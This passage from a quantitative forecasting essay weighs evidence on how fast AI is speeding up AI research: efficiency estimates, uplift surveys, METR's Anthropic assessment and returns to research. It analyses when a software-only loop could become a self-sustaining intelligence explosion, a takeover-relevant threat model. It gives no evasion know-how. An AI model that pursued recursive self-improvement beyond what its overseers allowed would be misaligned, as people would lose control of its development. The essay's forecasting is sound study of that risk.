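| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 models on standard texts | Pretraining | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | Mostly pretraining | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 benchmarks | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
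| MIRI | Least compute used at each ability level | Catching up to existing abilities | 60× | Depends on weights |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates, mainly from prices | Running models, partly training | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures: the eight-month halving time for pretraining, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a price-based estimate of about 3 times a year. These figures are similar, but they don't independently confirm one rate, because the first concerns the compute needed to train a model and the last concerns the cost of running one.

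### Why the estimates differ

Post-training explains part of the gap between 3 and 10. In this stage, which follows pretraining, laboratories teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems before answering. Ho and colleagues left it out of their 2024 study. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models matched ordinary models with about ten times the compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody has a good estimate of yearly progress from post-training alone, because laboratories publish little about how much compute they use for it.

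Laboratories once trained models on almost raw web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add text written by other models. If a better textbook lets a model learn the same thing from half as many tokens, that appears as a gain in efficiency in the Chinchilla formula. Ho and colleagues (2024) say that their method can't separate better text from better use of the same text. Ho now thinks that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

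Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But researchers usually leave the teacher's compute out of the count. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but not the compute needed to reach a new one. This is a good reason not to use MIRI's catch-up rate in a model of frontier research.

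The result also depends on the period chosen. In METR's updated tests, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, much faster than in the longer trend. With the same slope and a fourfold growth in compute, the calculation above would give a factor of about 18 a year instead of 3.4. This is too crude to use as an estimate because the slope comes from older models, but it shows how much of the disagreement the choice of dates can produce.

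Some of the spread is noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies a gain of more than 200 million times a year (5^12). Estimates still vary with more elaborate statistics. Ho and colleagues get about 4 or 5 times a year using the compute slope from either of the first two Llama generations, but about 20 using the slope from Llama 3.1, and they don't know why. Ho also points out that his 2024 paper treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Because of that assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

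A forecaster can reasonably use 3 for pretraining and 10 for training as a whole, as long as the forecast includes the range around each. The lower figure leaves out a stage that has produced many of the recent gains, so it isn't a more cautious estimate of the same quantity.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute whether the model is small or large, but that proportion can vary with scale. Suppose that reducible loss falls with compute^(−0.10) under an old method and compute^(−0.12) under a new one. Each tenfold increase in compute with the new method then cuts reducible loss by the same factor as a 16-fold increase with the old one. The efficiency gain therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 every time the laboratory uses ten times as much compute, even if nobody improves the method further.

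Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements since the LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

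They then trained each kind of network at a range of sizes. Old and new transformers had almost the same slope, so the improvements since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any size. LSTMs had a shallower slope than transformers. At the easiest loss target they compared, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one it needed 29 times less.

Extending these curves to about 10^22 operations, the trend for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to an early kind of transformer contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in larger models. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At the small scale of the experiments, the total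 gain is below 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes.

The 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 2.1 times a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) had extrapolated their own rate to a gain of about 22,000-fold, though they warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain that large. The experiments thus account for most of the earlier estimate, but much of the gain may have come from two discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries.

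A yearly rate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a scale and an older method for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

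This matters for automated research because a loop that improves only software does not get larger training runs. If companies had stopped adding compute in 2017, they would have missed most of the later gain from the transformer, however good their researchers were. Forecasters may overestimate the initial speed of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips if they assume it matches the historical rate of algorithmic progress.

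The experiments also have weaknesses. The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is for about 10^22, so the result depends on extrapolating a straight line across roughly five powers of ten. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well and almost no time on large LSTMs, which might do better with the same effort. The experiments also leave out post-training and don't test changes in data. Epoch AI notes that abilities kept improving over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

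Cunningham and colleagues add a different reason for doubt, which is that the past bias towards scale may partly reflect what researchers were looking for rather than what was possible. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them. Even so, the bias makes the conversion to ECI points less reliable. A tripling of efficiency is worth 7 points only if better methods can substitute for more compute, which they can't do if they need that compute to work.

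### Reading speed, generality and the ceiling from these series

The estimate of speed uses the yearly rate of progress as a baseline and expresses any speed-up as a multiple of it. If efficiency has always grown tenfold a year, there has been no speed-up, so a forecaster has to look for a change in the rate. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only at 2017 and did not consider it strong evidence of a lasting acceleration.

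The benchmark series has a clearer break. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that ability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. The break is weak evidence for an effect of automated research, because it came several months before the rise of reasoning models and the series does not show what caused it. Their test also falsely reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, on simulated data that had none. It is still useful as an early warning, because when all the simulated models sped up, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months.

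Uncertainty about the baseline rate of efficiency growth also makes forecasts of compounding uncertain, because this rate is the numerator in the return to research. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together.

Loss on Wikipedia articles provides almost no information about generality, and the ECI combines all abilities into one number, which hides the differences between them. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and the leading models rank differently on them. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170 points, but in software engineering it scores 164 against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. The 7-point gain from a tripling of efficiency is an average across the ECI's benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics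 and reasoning. Efficiency could triple for code and barely improve for legal advice, and the overall index might look much the same as if both had improved moderately.

Past efficiency gains of more than a thousandfold show that there was a lot of room for improvement in 2012, but not how much remains. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula limits how well any model can predict a given body of text. Forecasters need the ceiling on efficiency instead, which depends on how little compute a model could need to reach a given loss above E. None of these series has levelled off so far, but they all come from years when training compute was growing several-fold a year, so they don't show what happens to efficiency when compute stands still.

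## How to measure the present speed-up

To calculate the present speed-up, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI would improve if people did all the research. Nobody can observe that rate, so forecasters rely on substitutes. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are how much code a company writes, what share of its work AI leads, how productive its staff say they are, how people perform in controlled trials, and how fast its models gain ability. Weaker measures require more assumptions to estimate the pace of AI progress.

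### Code volume and AI-led work

In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a Cobb–Douglas formula, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results, to estimate what the eightfold figure might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

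The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether extra code is a good or a poor replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, people would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster, which would leave them plenty of time for everything else. If it is a good one, a speed-up of about five times is enough, because people choose to spend more time coding.

All of this assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain in research output falls to about twofold. People also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as a diagram of all the dependencies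 between tasks in a project. Kwa's best guess is still about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. That guess is for labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' work, not for how fast the models improve.

Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, a figure that covers more than coding. If those tasks took people no time and AI gave no help with the rest, the same staff would finish 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because nobody would have done some of the AI-led tasks by hand.

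### Self-reported uplift

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do extra tasks that matter little, so value is closer to what a forecaster needs. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the dashboard might barely improve the project.

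Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know its earlier findings on this kind of error, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also favour enthusiasts.

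Anthropic's internal polls have produced larger numbers. In March 2026 its staff put their median gain at fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defined this to mean that the company would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. He considered a gain that large very unlikely. By October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this average came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

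In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR now recommends asking managers how much more value their teams produce instead of asking individuals how much faster they feel they work.

### Controlled trials

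A randomised trial removes the need to guess what somebody would have done without AI. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

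That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and later evidence suggests a speed-up. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, with data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 per cent less time (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

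METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

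Trials give the most trustworthy answer about a given task, but they get harder to run as AI improves. They also measure time spent on open-source software, so they leave out the delays at frontier laboratories when research has to wait for chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The trend in model ability includes all such delays, because it measures the end product. The most detailed study of it inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined training metrics, training compute, headcount, AI usage and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They didn't ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment, although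 Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says a speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

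The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Because the index has no natural unit, any change in slope depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

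Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its time-horizon measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so neither can settle the question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work.

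Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that access to unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. It also weakens the case for a single jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos model, followed by progress at the old pace. Public models alone could fit that pattern, but the newest internal models lie too high for it. There could still have been both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the new slope begins ten weeks later. On this reading, the current pace may well be double the old one, but for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times.

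METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. At this stage, AI was mostly helping people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that it might soon.

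Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold anything "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the missing material: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need roughly this material to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. The public can examine the acceleration itself in some detail but must rely on METR for how much of it comes from AI.

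### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, it said AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public message that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version, as Brinsa describes it, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested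 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The criticism is fair, because an error of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measures, so the data could not support a claim to be on either side of the line. The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

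### From a doubling of progress to labour uplift

If AI progress really has doubled, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) The calculation has three steps:

1. Measured in logarithms, the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Assume that training compute keeps growing at its old pace. Algorithms then have to supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of it, they must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since the speed-up may be smaller than twofold or come only partly from AI.
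2. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Assume that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute also stays on its old path. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so the uplift has to be between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Assume that the human workforce keeps growing only at its old rate. AI must then provide more and more help just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at perhaps 10, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

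Jones's equation shows how the third step can lead to a number like that. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year but has grown 2.5 times as fast for the past four months. Efficiency is then about 1.7 times what it would have been at the normal rate. With a return to research of 1.2, making up for new ideas being harder to find takes 1.7^(1/1.2), or about 1.6, times as much labour. The second step gives 2.5² = 6.25, and multiplying that by 1.6 gives 10.

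An uplift of 10 means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents for speed and headcount, a company would need researchers about 6 times as fast, or 21 times as many researchers, to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

The weight on labour in the second step is the assumption to vary, because small changes in it have large effects. Greenblatt uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The table leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

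| Weight on labour | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2× as fast | Uplift needed for 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is only weak support, because emoji votes about personal speed could easily be off by a factor of two or three, and with an error of that size they would be consistent with any weight from 0.4 to 0.55.

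### Labour uplift is not the speed-up

The same calculation also works forwards. If researchers' output rises 2.8 times, Kwa's figure for the second quarter of 2026, algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 2.8). If algorithms supply half of all progress, the company's models improve only about 1.3 times as fast. A large uplift in output and Anthropic's cautious statement in April could therefore both be right. Reading "12 times faster" in a staff poll as a forecast of the next model is the most extreme case of mistaking researchers' output for the pace of overall progress.

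### The choice of baseline

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's comparison is with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a relatively slow period for Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

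*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, raises the more awkward possibility that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale training in reasoning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier, rather than from coding agents. The industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's reasoning models, but Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

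METR partly agrees with this, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. It disagrees about what sustains the pace now, and on that point it relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Until that evidence is public, a forecaster should give the multiple against both baselines, about 1.9 against Anthropic's own past and 1.4 against the industry's.

Past progress is also an imperfect guide to how fast researchers would progress today without AI. If ideas have become harder to find, unaided researchers would now progress more slowly than they did in 2024, so the measured speed-up is too low. It is too high if a new training method has made progress easier for everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, made recent progress easier.

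### Credit for extra compute

Kwa gives an example of how growth in compute can be mistaken for AI help. A laboratory's compute grows eightfold in two years while labour uplift reaches 3.5. With Greenblatt's weights, research output rises 8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55 ≈ 5.1-fold. AI help contributes a factor of only about 2 to that increase, and the added compute contributes a factor of about 2.5.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this reasoning to METR's 80 per cent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, their employer has good reason to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the gain. This attributes 44 points of METR's 80 per cent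 to AI and 36 to compute, with the other 20 points still unexplained. The split is consistent with interviews with Anthropic's staff, including one researcher who told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the argument relies on a weak assumption, that extra compute costs the same however much Anthropic wants. In practice, the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from customers. If each doubling made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, AI's share would return to 80 per cent. Tadepalli has no direct data on how Anthropic's experiment compute changed, so he used a model to estimate the 44 per cent figure.

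Whether to count the extra compute depends on the forecast. If Anthropic bought or moved chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole gain, and 80 per cent is the right share for forecasting what the company will do next. For forecasting a loop that improves software on a fixed stock of chips, the right share is closer to 44 per cent. If overall progress has doubled, the two shares correspond to speed-ups of about 1.8 and 1.4. Using the industry baseline of 1.4 instead of a doubling, they correspond to about 1.3 and 1.2.

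The same dispute affects what we can infer about bottlenecks from METR's result. Davidson argues that labour alone has now roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that this rules out the strictest models, in which more labour achieves almost nothing without more compute. He assumes that compute growth did not accelerate. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute rose along with labour, the doubling is much weaker evidence of how far AI researchers could get without new chips.

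## How to estimate whether the speed-up will grow or fade

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at one company, a forecaster needs to know whether that multiple will rise or fall. With a fixed stock of chips, this depends mainly on whether the return to research, r, is above or below 1. Many published estimates are so close to 1 that the answer depends on small choices about the data.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

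The usual way to estimate r is to divide the past logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 2.5-fold a year and growth in AI laboratory staff at about 2.4-fold a year, which gives r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

This shortcut is valid only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, because otherwise the ratio does not equal λ/β in Jones's equation. Suppose r is 1.2 and research effort suddenly starts growing twice as fast. Efficiency growth responds gradually, so the ratio first drops to 0.6, although r has not changed.

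Something like this may be happening now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out of their estimate, partly because their efficiency figure dates from 2024.

Research effort is also hard to define. Tadepalli counts people, while Cunningham and colleagues also include experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, and weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They reason that a company minimizing costs buys each input until an extra dollar brings the same gain everywhere, so spending shares show how much each input matters. Staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that total effort triples each year. Efficiency also triples in their calculation, which makes r exactly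 1. With Tadepalli's slower efficiency growth and this broader measure of effort, r would be about 0.84.

### Estimates from other kinds of software

The most detailed case for an r above 1 is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They start with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of researchers that fit on the same chips. One researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, or two months. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months for it, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the infinite series of doublings finishes in eight months.

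Ideas get harder to find whether the speed-up grows or fades. It grows if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before, and fades if each needs more. World population is Forethought's example of an r above 1. It took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years, from 1960 to 2000, to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Population growth has slowed since then, so centuries of acceleration did not guarantee further acceleration.

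For real software, Forethought relies mostly on Epoch AI's estimates for individual fields. The table adds later figures, including Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's figure for language models.

| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Forethought | Data needed to learn Atari games and similar tasks | 1.6 | |
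| Forethought | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Forethought | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining and all research inputs | 1 | |

Forethought also gets a value of about 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by 7 per cent growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees. The number of programmers is a poor measure of how many people worked on any one algorithm, so this estimate deserves almost no weight.

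Eth and Davidson then make two adjustments, both judgements, that raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 4. The gains from better training methods multiply with those from better tools and faster running, which might as much as double r. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Without these adjustments, most of the estimates that bear on AI lie between 0.8 and 2.

All these figures come from years when computing power was growing, so Forethought halves its range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. This is equivalent to assuming that thinking and experiments matter equally and that only the thinking can grow. Halving also lowers Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.5, and Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 to just under 1. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found could lower r much further. Tadepalli calculates that improvements that work equally well at any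 scale raised efficiency by only about 9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023. If a software-only loop could find only these improvements, r would be about 0.1.

Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Forethought supposes that the first doubling of software takes a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures ignore the work that parallel researchers duplicate. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for extra labour, an r of 3 shortens each doubling by only 13 per cent. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so also depends on how much work is duplicated.

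### A second return, for the share of tasks AI can do

Tadepalli's other condition is that the tasks only people can do disappear fast enough. He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast they disappear. In METR's task suite, longer tasks are rarer, and the rate at which they thin out implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration.

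He then draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. The share of draws that accelerate rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. His efficiency figure comes mainly from data for April 2024 to November 2025, but his staffing figure starts in late 2022. The model also leaves out two factors. Including experiment compute could lower the result, and including AI that chooses research directions better than any human could raise it.

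### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same question from the other end, by calculating how much AI would have to help researchers for acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition is

r × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold of efficiency > 1

The last term is about 6.5. With r at 1, the middle term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

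Suppose that efficiency triples. With r at 1, ideas become so much harder to find that keeping up the old pace takes three times the research effort. The tripling also makes models about 7 points better. The pace holds if that improvement triples what the laboratory's researchers achieve, and falls if the gain is smaller. To triple over 7 points, what they achieve must grow by a little over 15 per cent with each point, compounded.

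Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent a point, so the loop was not yet strong enough for the speed-up to grow. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

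### Testing the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take threefold efficiency growth from a study of pretraining. This calculation, which is not in their paper, instead uses Epoch AI's guess of tenfold growth for the whole training process. If effort still triples each year, r becomes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 1 ÷ (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7 per cent, and the same 9 per cent now exceeds it. Both efficiency rates are defensible, so the published conclusion depends on which one a forecaster picks.

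The reversal also depends heavily on how many points an e-fold is worth. At 6.5 points per e-fold, tenfold efficiency growth alone adds 15 points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, so at that rate extra training compute can have contributed little. If compute contributed more, each e-fold must be worth fewer points, and at half the value the threshold returns to 15 per cent.

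A larger problem is that the 9 per cent is calculated as if labour uplift were a gain in research as a whole. If thinking has a weight of one half, research effort only doubles, and the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is below both thresholds.

Newer reports of uplift are much higher. But the internal model behind the twelvefold figure from October 2026 has no published ECI score, so the table shows two possible gaps between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller gap is generous because it assumes the internal model is no better than Opus 4.8.

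| Reported uplift | ECI points gained | Gain per point if all of it counts | Gain per point if thinking is half of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (high answer in METR's survey) | 16 | 4% | 2% |
| 4× (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | 16 | 9% | 4% |
| 12× (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 16 | 16% | 8% |
| 12× (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 25 | 10% | 5% |

The last column is the better guide to a loop on fixed chips, and only one of its entries passes even the 7 per cent threshold. But the entries are averages over the whole period, and the latest points matter more. The reported uplift tripled between March and October. If the models gained 10 points in that time, each point corresponded to an 11 per cent increase in uplift, or 5.5 per cent after halving.

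Another method doesn't rely on staff polls. Cunningham and colleagues use older data on how training and running costs trade off to infer that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the model. The gain in research per point is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. A laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget this way to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and between a quarter and a half to reach the 7 per cent threshold. Laboratories don't publish this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising fast.

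On present evidence, a self-sustaining software loop was unlikely in spring 2026 but is hard to rule out now. Passing the threshold for a few months would not show that the speed-up will last, because it can end when one component has no improvements left.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

The strength of the loop depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which works like the σ in Tadepalli's model but can exceed 1.

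*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows why 1 is the dividing line. Below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers are at work. Growth can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, and in that case human researchers alone would already have caused an explosion. Above 1, the usual condition on r applies.

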